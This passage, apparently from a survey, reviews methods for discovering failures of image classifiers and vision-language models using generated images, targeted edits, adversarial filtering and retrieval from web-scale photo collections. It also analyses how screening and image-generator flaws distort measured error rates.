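For crayfish, the sentence that remained was "it is in a net". It raised the classifier's error rate from 0.93% to 6.31%. The share of crayfish labelled as chain-link fences rose about 3,700-fold, from 0.00047% to 1.73%. The ratio is so large because the mistake almost never happens on plain pictures. Wiles and colleagues had to generate about 4.3 million plain pictures to collect 20 such errors, but only 1,200 pictures of crayfish in nets. In photographs from a web search, the classifier also labelled four of 30 crayfish in nets as chain-link fences, and none of 30 ordinary crayfish.

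The percentages don't apply to photographs, perhaps because the generator produces clear, typical animals. The same classifier had an error rate of 18% on ImageNet's test photographs of crayfish. The useful result is the difference in error rate between the two sets of generated pictures.

Wiles and colleagues picked the classes for this experiment at random but chose by hand which wrong labels to look for. In a larger run without manual choices, the pipeline found 36 more confusions. For example, the classifier labelled 0.30% of jeep images as snowplows, but 17.86% when the jeeps were parked in snow.

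Starting from plain descriptions limits what the pipeline can find, because it learns only from mistakes on the scenes that the generator draws by default. For Persian cats, it found that a green background raised the error rate from 0.11% to 0.64%. It missed a much stronger failure, an error rate of 8.15% when the cat was walking in snow, probably because few of the pictures generated from plain descriptions showed snow.

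### Sweeping through combinations

Metzen and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the properties into the descriptions. They compared the two approaches on cars, with 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. Among 40,000 pictures generated from "An image of a car", the rarest combination made up less than 0.01%. When the descriptions cycled through all the combinations, each made up at least 0.5% of the pictures, compared with 1% if the shares were equal. The figures are approximate because CLIP classified the pictures, but the difference is far too large to be explained by CLIP's errors.

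In their main experiment, they looked for minivans that classifiers mistake for other vehicles. They varied the viewpoint (4 values), size (4), colour (13), weather (6) and background (15), which gives 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of values for any three properties appeared at least once. This is close to the minimum, because colour, weather and background alone have 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations, and each needs its own test.

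The generator made 16 pictures for each description. For every wrong label, the researchers ranked the descriptions by the median probability the classifier gave that label. They used the median so that a few bad pictures wouldn't decide the ranking. In a separate test with 20 planted weaknesses, 16 pictures per description gave nearly the best possible results.

One of the worst descriptions was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows. The test needed a large sample because the worst of 1,230 groups of 16 pictures will look bad partly by chance. Changing only one property of an ordinary minivan picture didn't fool the model. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are orange and in snowy forests more often than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the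 fact that there is no plow.

They also found 16 real photographs that matched the description, and each of the five classifiers labelled between six and eight of them as snowplows. One of these classifiers made this mistake on only 1% of the generated pictures. Sixteen selected photographs can't establish a rate, but they suggest that a low error rate on generated pictures doesn't guarantee a low one on real photographs.

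A second sweep covered pictures of people. For some descriptions, such as old African men with long hair, one model scored the label "ape" above the label for humans on up to 25% of the pictures. Such a mistake is offensive even when rare, so it is worth searching for. However, the pictures closely resembled each other, so Metzen and colleagues think the weakness probably affects a narrower group than the one described.

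The sweep can only find failures that involve the listed properties, so it would miss the crayfish failure if nobody listed nets. It also covers only 6.6% of all possible combinations in the minivan experiment, so it can miss a failure that requires four or five particular values. The approach suits a developer who knows the conditions in which a product will operate, while Wiles and colleagues' pipeline is better for finding a property that nobody has thought of.

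### Editing one part of a real photograph

Editing a photograph gives a closer comparison than generating two pictures, because much of the original image remains. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates such edits. A captioner describes a photograph, and a language model then changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of image (for example, from a photograph to a painting). A filter removes changes that would affect the correct label, and an image editor based on Stable Diffusion alters the photograph to match the new caption.

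The classifier recognised a dog sled in a photograph of huskies pulling it, but not after an edit turned the huskies into schnauzers. The training photographs probably contained few schnauzers pulling sleds, so the classifier seems to have learned the breed as part of what a dog sled looks like. An ordinary test set would hardly reveal this, since its dog sleds are pulled by the usual breeds too.

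Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on an object's surroundings. Accuracy was 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the originals. When they reconstructed the photographs with the same editor without changing the captions, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. This control rules out damage from the reconstruction as the cause of the drop, but not damage from the edits, which change the images much more.

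Fifteen people checked 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. If a model got all of the other 5% wrong, its accuracy would fall from 85.4% to 81.1% even if the edits exposed no real weakness. That could explain all of the 4.2-point drop of the least affected model, but only about a third of the 8.0-point drop of the most affected one. Consistent changes within a class, like the one for dog sleds, are therefore more convincing evidence of a weakness than the average drops.

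The image editor may also change more than the new caption requires. When the language model replaced "woman" with "lifeguard", the editor made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. If the classifier then fails, the new occupation may not be the cause. Because the method changes one element at a time, it would probably miss failures that appear only when several properties change together, such as the orange minivan.

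### Keeping only the pictures that fool several models

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combined 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials to generate pictures such as a backpack in a wheat field or a knitted backpack. This is also a sweep, but it produces a fixed test set instead of a list of descriptions. Most of the generated pictures were easy. One version of CLIP got about 94% to 96% of them right, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet photographs.

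To make the test harder, the researchers kept only pictures that four models all got wrong. People then removed any that were unclear or showed the wrong object, leaving 4,835. Models not used in the selection also did badly. For example, ResNet101, a standard classifier, scored 67.7% on ImageNet and 12.6% on the new set.

It would be easy to conclude that unusual backgrounds and materials defeat image models. But the team also applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the scores fell even further:

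| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D | ImageNet photographs that fooled the selecting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (a version not used for selection) | 68.0% | 21.9% | 11.1% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 49.7% | 41.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

Zhang, Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that generated pictures are as good as photographs for finding failures that models share. That seems right, but the comparison also shows that selection alone can produce scores this low, even without unusual scenes. Random guessing would score 50% on the test given to the two VLMs, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, because they had to choose between the right label and the wrong label that one of the selecting models rated most likely.

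### From a written task to a finished test

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of selection into a general tool for testing VLMs. A developer describes what to test, how to build the images and what form the questions should take. GPT-5.4 then writes a detailed specification for each test case, including the image prompts, the questions and the correct answers. Image models draw the scene and edit it if the task requires. Another VLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, tries to answer the questions, and the system discards the cases it gets right. People check the rest, and can correct the questions and answers or have a faulty part of an image redrawn.

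The main test, SABRE-Prior, has 600 images and 1,000 questions about scenes that contradict what one would expect. Its four parts contain 100 cases each:

- **Context:** an unexpected object replaces an ordinary one, such as a bagel in place of a roll of tape on a warehouse shelf.
- **Texture:** a familiar object has the wrong surface, such as a furry mug.
- **Attribute:** an object has an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs.
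- **Language:** the question asks about something the picture can't show, such as the contents of a closed box, and the right answer is "unknown".

Six VLMs available in July 2026 had average scores across the four parts ranging from 17.8% (Grok 4.3) to 31.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). No model scored above 10% on the context part, where a case counts as correct only if the model answers four yes-or-no questions correctly. In the bagel example, the questions are whether the tape and the bagel are each visible before and after the edit. The models often noticed the new object but also reported that the old one was still there. After the edit, GPT-5.4 was right about the new object in 82% of cases and about the old one in 3%.

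The averages combine different abilities. Claude's lead comes from the language part, where it scored 58% and the others scored between 11% and 29%. Lan and colleagues point out that this part also depends on how readily a model answers that it doesn't know. Without the language part, Gemini would have the highest average. This is odd because Gemini did the filtering, and if the test contained only cases it had failed, it should score close to zero throughout. It did score 0% on context, but it scored 52% on texture. The corrections and repairs that people made after the filtering may partly explain this.

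The test conditions probably lowered the scores as well, because Lan and colleagues switched off reasoning for at least four of the six models and told all six to answer without explanation.

To check whether the generated images were causing the failures, the researchers edited 20 real photographs for the attribute task. Gemini answered 30% of these correctly, compared with 26% of the generated images. With only 20 photographs, Gemini's true accuracy on such photographs could plausibly be anywhere between about 15% and 50%.

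### Why a screened test can't give a failure rate

Suppose a generator draws 10,000 valid pictures, and models A and B each get 500 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. They make 300 of these errors on the same pictures. A developer who keeps only A's errors has a test of 500 pictures, on which A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although both models are right 95% of the time on the full set. If the two models' errors were unrelated, they would share about 25, and B would score 95% on the test. B's error rate on the screened test is

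$$P(B\text{ wrong}\mid A\text{ wrong})=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B\text{ both wrong})}{P(A\text{ wrong})}$$

This measures how far B shares A's weaknesses. It can't give B's overall error rate, because that also depends on the pictures A got right, which the developer has thrown away.

Lan and colleagues' rough estimates for the context task indicate the size of the effect. Out of 100 candidate cases, Gemini fails about 50, and people keep about 40 of these after checking and repairs. The other 50, which Gemini passes, are discarded. If those are all valid, Gemini fails on 40 of 90 valid cases, or 44%, compared with 100% on the finished test.

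Even the full set of candidates wouldn't give the failure rate in ordinary use. That rate is an average over all kinds of input $k$, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$P(\text{error})=\sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{error}\mid k)$$

Experiments on generated images can help estimate the second factor, the error rate on a given kind of picture. They can't help estimate the first, how often that kind of picture occurs, because the researchers decide how many images of bagels on warehouse shelves to generate. A developer would have to get those frequencies from real use.

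Screening can also distort comparisons between models. Part of *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, was filtered to remove questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that related GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered part. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested the effect more systematically on language tasks. Filtering with a strong model pushed scores on two tasks into a range of about 35% to 45%, narrow enough that a few answers could change the ranking. Filtering could also unfairly disadvantage models built from the same pretrained model as the filter.

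*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) argues that many test items contain superficial clues, and that filtering out those items gives a more reliable picture of progress. On ImageNet, filtering lowered the best score by 20 points. A filtered test can show whether a new model still has an old weakness without spending effort on items that every model gets right, but it can't measure how common the weakness is.

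Keeping only the images that a model fails on also raises the share of faulty images, such as a bee drawn in place of a fly. Lan and colleagues estimate that, of 50 apparent failures, people would reject ten and repair another ten. Images of unusual scenes are especially likely to be faulty, since generators seem to favour familiar scenes, as *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) notes.

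Developers can remove faulty images without favoring the ones that models get wrong. For *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), five people reviewed 18,000 generated image-caption pairs and removed those that didn't match. Since this rule doesn't depend on any model's answers, a model's error rate on the remaining pairs is a fair estimate of its error rate on similar scenes that the generator can draw correctly.

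## Searches through large collections of real photographs

A developer can search for a real photograph of an orange minivan in a snowy forest instead of generating an image of one. Labelled datasets are usually too small for this. If a scene appears in one of every ten million photographs, a validation set of 50,000 will almost certainly not include it, but a web collection of five billion will contain about 500 examples.

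The photographs in these collections are not labelled by scene, so developers use CLIP, or a similar pair of encoders, to find the images whose embeddings are closest to that of a written description. They compute the image embeddings once and store them. *INQUIRE* (Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues, 2024) explains that each new search then requires only one new embedding, that of the description, and that approximate methods find its nearest neighbours almost instantly.

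A search always returns the images nearest to the description, even if nothing in the collection fits it. A person or another model must therefore check the results before they can count as evidence.

### AdaVision and its user study

In AdaVision, a system by Gao and colleagues, the user enters a topic, such as "stop sign in snow", and marks the model's result on each retrieved photograph as passed, failed or off-topic.

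The next search uses these marks. In simplified form, its query is

$$q=(1-\lambda)\,t+\lambda\,v$$

where $t$ is the embedding of the topic's text, $v$ combines the embeddings of images already in the topic, with a preference for failures, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$ the system repeats the text search, and at $\lambda=1$ it looks only for images like those it has already found. Suppose a detector copes with snowy roadsides but misses signs with snow stuck to them. The failures pull the query towards covered signs, and after a few rounds the user may notice the difference and rename the topic. The text keeps the query from drifting too far from stop signs.

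When a topic stops yielding anything new, GPT-3 suggests others, and the user chooses which to explore.

Gao and colleagues tested the system with 40 participants, who found serious failures in leading models for classification, object detection and image captioning. The approach suits captioning because a caption can be wrong in many ways that a fixed list of labels doesn't cover, but a person can still mark it as passed or failed.

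Models failed two to three times as often on the groups that AdaVision's users found as on those from automatic methods that cluster errors, such as Domino. The difference has several possible causes. Domino can only group errors from a labelled dataset, and a strong model makes few of them there, while AdaVision's users could search billions of images. The users could also abandon a topic that produced few failures. And Domino often gives its groups the wrong name, so new images that fit the name may be easy for the model. The comparison supports using people and web-scale search together, but it doesn't show how much each contributes. Giving Domino more labelled images, or limiting the users to Domino's dataset, would help separate their effects.

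The adaptive search also makes failure rates easy to misread. Suppose a model fails on 4 of the 20 images from the first search and on 12 of the 20 from the third. Because the third search targeted images like the earlier failures, its results don't mean that the model fails on 60% of stop signs in snow.

### How DASH searches without a person

AdaVision needs a person in every round. In *DASH* (2025), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein automate the search by looking only for object hallucinations, where a VLM says that an object is in an image when it isn't. They ask the VLM a yes-or-no question about whether it can see the object, and use a separate object detector to check whether the object is there.

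DASH has two ways of starting a search. In the first, DASH-LLM, a language model writes descriptions of scenes that don't contain the object but might make the VLM report it. DASH uses each description as a text query. This can work well when people often write about the object and the scene together, but it is limited to associations the language model can produce.

The second, DASH-OPT, uses an image as the search key. A text-to-image generator draws a picture, and the program repeatedly adjusts the generator's input $c$ to reduce the loss

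$$L(c)=-\log p_{\text{VLM}}\big(\text{yes}\mid G(c)\big)-\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object}\mid G(c))\big)$$

where $G(c)$ is the picture, $p_{\text{VLM}}$ is the probability that the VLM answers "yes", and $p_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's probability that the object is present. Suppose the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a picture and the detector gives the object 0.05. The loss is then about 0.16. For a picture that really shows the object, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.9, which gives a much higher loss of 2.31. The program therefore moves towards pictures that fool the VLM but not the detector. Because it adjusts the generator's input instead of individual pixels, the result should look like a natural image and not like crafted noise.

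DASH uses the generated picture only to retrieve similar real images, and keeps those for which the VLM answers "yes" and the detector doesn't find the object. An unrealistic picture may cause the search to miss a failure, but it can't be wrongly counted as one, as it could be in the experiments on generated images.

In both routes, each image that passes the filter then becomes a new search key, and the similar images it retrieves go through the same filter. *Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved* (2025) supports this use of real images. In its test across fourteen datasets, real example images were better search keys than pictures from Stable Diffusion, by an average of 11.6% when the search used images alone. Finally, DASH groups the remaining images with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people.

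Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on three VLMs, PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, with 380 kinds of object. They found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters, an average of 50 images per cluster and about 17 clusters for each combination of model and object. One cluster contains photographs of bath bombs, scented balls that fizz in bathwater, in which the VLM wrongly reports a bathtub. Another links leopards with beads. A language model might well suggest bath bombs if asked what could make a VLM wrongly report a bathtub, but beads are a less obvious guess for a leopard.

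When people checked a sample of the images, they found that 5.2% did contain the object, 7.8% were ambiguous, and the remaining 87% were clear mistakes. If the sample is representative, about 49,000 of the 950,000 images contain the object. A few such images in a cluster of 50 don't matter much, but a cluster would be worthless if the detector had missed the object in most of its images.

DASH also misses real failures if a pattern leads both the detector and the VLM to report an object that is absent, because it discards those images. MultiMon similarly discards caption pairs that both of its encoders confuse. DASH also can't find the opposite mistake, in which a VLM overlooks an object that is present.

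The clusters don't give failure rates because, as in other tests of this kind, they include only images that fooled the VLM. A developer who wants a rate also needs to record how many similar images the filter rejected because the VLM answered correctly. The images are still useful for testing other VLMs, many of which make the same mistakes, and for retraining, which DASH and AdaVision both tried.

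### Retrieved images compared with generated ones

The main advantage of retrieval is that real photographs show objects as they are. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for training by retraining CLIP on either images from Stable Diffusion or images retrieved from LAION-2B, the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. On a test of recognising aircraft models, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Across five recognition tasks, retrieved images always did at least as well as generated ones.

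Geng and colleagues attribute part of the gap to blurs and similar flaws, and part to distorted object details. They studied training, but the same problems would affect a test.

Generating images can work better than searching for them when the scene is unusual. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers whether images showed a requested object and a requested change, such as "at night" or "in the snow". The images came from the search engine Bing, a CLIP search of LAION-5B, or a version of Stable Diffusion that had learned what each object looks like in ImageNet. The generated images showed the requested change more often than Bing's did. The LAION search did about as well as generation on the change, but its images more often lacked the object. For uncommon combinations, such as a plate in an unusual place, the searches often returned images that showed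 only the object or only the setting.

A search for a plate on a beach may return a photograph of a beach without a plate. An AdaVision user has to mark that photograph as off-topic and keep looking. DASH searches for images that make the VLM report an absent object, so the same photograph is a valid find if the VLM reports a plate in it. Photographs without a plate are much easier to find than photographs with a plate in a particular unusual place.

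Real photographs can also differ from the original data in ways the developer didn't intend. When Vendrow, Jain and colleagues looked for plates with utensils, both Bing and ordinary Stable Diffusion returned almost only empty plates, whereas ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. The missing food can make grass look like a much more severe weakness than it is. An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates that ordinary Stable Diffusion generated in grass. With plates more like ImageNet's, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it. On empty plates it was 6%. The researchers then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and confirmed that the missing food was the main cause of the low accuracy.

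Johnson and colleagues compare two searches as a precaution, but comparing a search for plates in grass with one for plates in general wouldn't solve this problem. Accuracy on empty plates is already so low that grass can hardly lower it further, so the comparison could miss the real drop of 15 points. Checking what the retrieved images have in common besides the requested property is therefore worthwhile.

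### The blind spots of the search encoder

A suitable photograph is useful only if the encoder ranks it high enough for someone to see it. Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues tested how well encoders rank matching images among five million wildlife photographs, using 250 descriptions from experts, such as "Alligator lizards mating". Their main score for a search is 100 when the top 50 results contain as many matching images as possible and all the matches come first. The score falls when irrelevant images rank above matching ones.

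The largest of OpenAI's original CLIP models in the test scored 14.4, and the best encoder of this type scored 34.2. Geng and colleagues used the same kind of CLIP model to search LAION-2B, so this weakness affects tools that developers use. The test's descriptions are harder than "banana on a beach", and retrieval tests with everyday captions give much better results. But those tests often search only a few thousand images, so far fewer wrong images can rank above the right one.

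Even the low scores may be somewhat too high, because the answer list could be missing photographs that all CLIP-type encoders rank very low. When species labels couldn't narrow the search, the annotators looked for matching photographs only among the top results of another CLIP-type model, and they stopped after at least 100 irrelevant results in a row.

These errors especially hinder failure discovery when the model under test has similar weaknesses. CLIP barely distinguishes a few books from many, so a developer who wants to know whether a VLM miscounts books can't rely on CLIP to find suitable photos of shelves. CLIP also handles negation poorly, which makes a search for streets without cars unreliable.

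The highest-ranked images can also be an unrepresentative sample even when they all fit the description. Johnson and colleagues had already seen CLIP favour clear, typical views of broccoli. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for such preferences automatically. A captioner describes the images, a language model extracts the things it mentions, and the program calculates, for each property $e$,

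$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

the share of top results with the property minus its share of the whole collection. When they searched a collection of faces for "person" with an encoder called AIMv2, Asian women were over-represented by 18.7 percentage points and smiling people by 12.3. One version of CLIP over-represented Asian women by only 5.7 points, and another under-represented smiling people by 8.7, so the bias depends on the encoder. Of 15 differences that the team could check on a second collection of faces, 14 had the same direction.

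Such a preference can change a measured failure rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of smiling faces and 30% of other faces, and 40% of the people in the collection are smiling. Its overall error rate is 22%. If 52% of the people in the search results are smiling, the measured rate is 19.6%. The difference is small, but it would grow if the encoder had a stronger preference or if the model were wrong much more often on the under-represented faces.

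Developers can rely less on a single encoder. Vendrow, Pantazis and colleagues found that results improve when a stronger multimodal model reorders the top images, although this can't recover a photograph that the first search missed. Geng and colleagues also searched the captions that accompany web images for the name of the object. This works for something concrete like a fire lily, which a caption is likely to name, but less well for a lined texture. If neither search finds a scene, the collection may not contain it, and Geng and colleagues consider image generators a promising way to produce such missing combinations.

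## Does the image generator distort the result?

An image generator's weaknesses can distort a test in three ways. The picture may not match the description, as when the generator draws a red tomato instead of a pink one. It may match the description but look unnatural or atypical. The generator may also be unable to draw the scene, so nobody finds out whether the model under test can handle it.

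### How mismatched pictures create a gap

Suppose a developer compares a common slice, where 2% of the generated pictures don't match the description, with a rare slice, where 10% don't. The scoring program uses the description as the correct answer, so it marks even a correct response wrong when the picture doesn't match. A model that never makes a mistake will then have a measured error rate of 2% in the common slice and 10% in the rare one, an 8-point gap that comes entirely from the generator.

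More generally, if a share $m$ of the pictures are mismatches and the model's true error rate is $e$, the measured error rate is

$$E=m+(1-m)\,e$$

If the true error rate is 5% in both slices, the measured rate is 6.9% in the common slice and 14.5% in the rare one. In the rare slice, 69% of the apparent failures are faulty pictures, so a developer who looks through the failures will mostly see the generator's mistakes.

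A developer who knows $m$ can solve the equation for $e$, but estimating $m$ requires checking many pictures. Ten mismatches among 100 pictures are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 17%. That uncertainty is larger than the effect of the flower on the fly classifier.

Mismatches can also hide a real failure if the generator draws the object but leaves out the difficult condition. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 30% of minivans in snow and 5% of other minivans. If 40% of the pictures generated to show minivans in snow contain no snow, the measured error rate for minivans in snow is only 20%.

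### Generators struggle with some of the concepts under test

Mismatches do more harm because they are more common for some kinds of picture than for others. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) note in *FineGRAIN* that generators often get details such as the number and colour of objects wrong. VLMs have trouble with counting too.

Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared VLMs and image generators directly in *AMVICC*. They started from the 300 questions in MMVP, a test built from image pairs that CLIP confuses. For each question they wrote one prompt for the general scene, such as a dog in grass, and one that added the detail the question asks about, such as the dog looking to the right. They gave the original questions to 11 VLMs and the 600 prompts to three image generators, and people judged the pictures. A VLM gets a pair of questions right only if both its answers are right, and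 an image generator only if both its pictures with the added detail are right.

| Category | VLMs: pairs right (average of 11) | Generators: pairs right (average of 3) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: single pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and relations | 52% | 50% | 91% |
| Quantity and count | 56% | 47% | 75% |
| Orientation and direction | 57% | 51% | 97% |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 58% | 78% | 100% |
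| State and condition | 63% | 57% | 94% |
| Text | 67% | 38% | 79% |
| Structure | 69% | 73% | 97% |
| Colour and appearance | 75% | 81% | 96% |
| Presence of specific features | 80% | 57% | 86% |

Basappa and colleagues conclude that image generators and VLMs often share failures, which holds for counting and position but isn't a general rule. Across the nine categories, the correlation between the generators' averages and the VLMs' averages is only about 0.33, and some categories are tiny (text has just seven pairs). Generators do much worse than VLMs at text and at including or leaving out specific features, but better at viewpoint.

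The last column matters most to a developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was the best of the three generators, but 25% of its counting pictures were wrong, compared with 4% of its colour pictures. If a VLM that made no mistakes were scored against the prompts, it would therefore appear 21 percentage points worse at counting than at colour. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the weakest generator, the same VLM would appear to have error rates of 50% for counting and 21% for colour.

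Better prompts or repeated attempts may not help much. When Basappa and colleagues had GPT-5 reword a sample of the prompts for DALL·E 3, accuracy didn't improve. In each of three runs with the original wording, DALL·E 3 got all the general scenes right but 10% to 15% of the pictures with the added detail wrong.

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) tests the image generator itself, looking for the simplest descriptions it gets wrong. The search combines 758 objects and other things with 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. It starts with a single object ("dog"), then adds one attribute ("jumping dog"), then a second. The generator draws 25 pictures for each description, and a VLM picks what each picture shows from a list of similar options. If fewer than 80% of the VLM's choices match the description, the description counts as a failure and the search doesn't extend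 it. A small model learns from the results so far to predict which descriptions will fail, and testing these first roughly doubles the speed of the search.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of the 758 single objects (21%), and the newer SDXL Turbo failed on 91 (12%). With one attribute added, 84% of the tested descriptions failed with the older generator and 72% with the newer one. The search found 247,430 failures for the older generator and 439,942 for the newer one, because a better generator fails later, which leaves more descriptions to test. The share of tested descriptions that failed fell from 56% to 42%.

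These counts are probably too high. The VLM that judged the pictures agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. A description counts as a failure when more than 20% of the choices are wrong, so the VLM's own mistakes can account for much of that 20%. Many of the failures also overlap, as with HiBug2's slices. The results for single objects are more convincing because the VLM is much more reliable on them.

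When these generators fail, they often replace something unusual with something common. Chen and colleagues report that SDXL Turbo draws a paper airplane instead of a paper helicopter, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often draws a red tomato instead of a pink one. If a classifier labels the red tomato "tomato", the scoring program marks the answer as correct, and the developer may conclude that pink tomatoes cause no trouble. If a filter removes the red tomatoes instead, the test may contain hardly any pink ones, and the developer could still miss a real weakness.

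The concepts an image generator draws badly may well be the ones that most need testing. Chen and colleagues found that the objects and attributes Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew badly were rarer on average than the others in a sample of one million items from its training data. A model under test that learned from similar web data was probably trained on few examples of them too. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because the generator also failed on fairly common concepts such as badminton.

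### Adapting the generator to the real data

Even a picture that matches its description can mislead, as the empty plates in grass showed. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by teaching the generator what each class looks like in the original dataset.

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues used a technique called textual inversion, which leaves the generator unchanged and adds a new word to its vocabulary. The word's embedding is meaningless at first, and the program repeatedly adjusts it until descriptions containing the word help the generator reproduce the dataset's photographs of, say, plates. The developer can then ask for "a photo of a [new word] in the grass". They learned a word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The learned words also capture features that the class names don't convey, such as a particular subspecies of wolf.

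With the adapted generator, putting blueberries on a plate greatly reduced a classifier's accuracy, as did removing the audience from a theatre stage. With ordinary prompts, accuracy was low whatever the description added, so the experiment couldn't have isolated the effect of either change.

The method needs photographs of every class. It corrects only how the object looks, so the generator must still be able to draw the new condition. If nearly all the photographs of a class share a background, the new word may also encode that background and make it harder to change.

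### Comparisons with real photographs

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether VLMs know which region of the world a food, sport or custom belongs to, has the clearest recent comparison of real and generated images. For 100 facts, it compares real photographs with pictures from two versions of Google's image generator. Three VLMs averaged 76.3% on the photographs, 55.0% on pictures from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 74.7% on pictures from the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer using the older generator would therefore have underestimated the VLMs by 21 points, compared with less than two points using the newer one.

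This is good evidence that a better generator can bring average scores close to those on photographs. However, a VLM with equal averages on both sets could still fail on different facts in each. The prompts also named the region, so the generator may have added regional clues that made up for other flaws.

Other comparisons differ on whether generated pictures are harder or easier than photographs. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (2024) reports that VLMs described more things that weren't there in synthetic images than in natural images with matching content. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports that VLMs agreed less with people about synthetic street scenes than about photographs. *What's in Common?* (2025) also found synthetic images harder, but those images included oddities such as a rubber duck as big as a remote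 control, which may explain the difference.

Generated pictures are often easier to classify, as with Wiles and colleagues' crayfish and the unscreened pictures that Zhang, Pan and colleagues made for ImageNet-D. Prompt length may explain part of the disagreement, since a short prompt tends to produce a typical picture of the object, while a prompt for a complicated scene gives the generator more chances to make a mistake.

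Visual style may matter less than content. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) replaced cartoon-like pictures with more realistic ones in 45 test items, and the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

For failure discovery, a constant difference between generated and real pictures wouldn't matter. Let $d$ be the error rate on generated pictures minus the error rate on photographs of the same kind. Then

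$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+\big(d_{\text{slice}}-d_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

If generated pictures add two points of error to both the slice and the baseline, the gap between them doesn't change, but if they add 12 points to the slice and two to the baseline, they create a false gap of ten points. Tan and colleagues' difference of less than two points is an average over many kinds of picture, so it doesn't show how much $d$ varies from one kind to another.

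### Whether newer generators have solved the problem

Newer generators follow descriptions much better. In AMVICC, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got both pictures right in 83% of pairs, compared with 35% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. But Lan and colleagues' 2026 estimates for SABRE showed that mismatches remain common in difficult scenes.

A generator that follows prompts better doesn't necessarily produce a realistic range of pictures. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training pictures for 200 ImageNet classes. When the prompts contained only the class name, the newer generators produced worse training data, because their pictures were less varied and had less realistic textures. The newer generators' pictures were also increasingly easy to classify for classifiers trained on photographs. A test that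 uses short prompts may therefore understate a classifier's failures more with a new generator than with an old one. Detailed descriptions made the pictures more varied but improved the textures little.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) also reports both progress and remaining differences. A VLM described 10,400 ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats, and four generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, redrew them from the descriptions (one redrew only 1,000). A neural network could tell the photographs from the generated pictures almost perfectly. The pictures could still be useful for testing, because the network may rely on traces that don't affect how other models label an animal.

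The same study trained 90 classifiers on generated pictures. Their error rates on generated pictures explained up to 92% of the variation in their error rates on photographs. This is encouraging, but most models that discovery methods test were trained on photographs, so the result may not carry over to them. It also covers only overall error rates, and two classifiers with the same overall rate can have quite different weaknesses.

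### What the remedies leave uncorrected

*Human checks* are the most direct way to remove mismatches. They also show how common mismatches are if people check the pictures the model got right as well as those it got wrong. Three people reviewed 500 of Tan and colleagues' pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and at least two rejected 27 of them (5.4%). If the sample is representative, about 265 of all 4,916 pictures are bad, though the rate may vary widely between slices. The reviewers accepted pictures with minor flaws, and people may not notice an unnatural texture that affects a model. They also can't check scenes that the generator never produces.

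*Similarity filters* take much less effort. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues kept a picture only if its CLIP embedding was close enough to both the object's name and the requested change. They set the threshold for the object so that 80% of real ImageNet photographs would pass. Of the generated pictures with no requested change, 92.6% passed, which suggests that their CLIP embeddings are more typical of their class than those of real photographs. The share fell to 80.3% for objects in grass, 48.3% for objects in rain and 29.9% for objects with a person.

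Crowd workers confirmed that filtering improved the pictures, but the filter can also remove valid ones, and it can't reliably catch errors that CLIP misses, such as the wrong number of books on a shelf. After filtering, some classes had fewer than five pictures left for a given change. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues excluded these classes from that comparison, so the change's effect on them wasn't measured.

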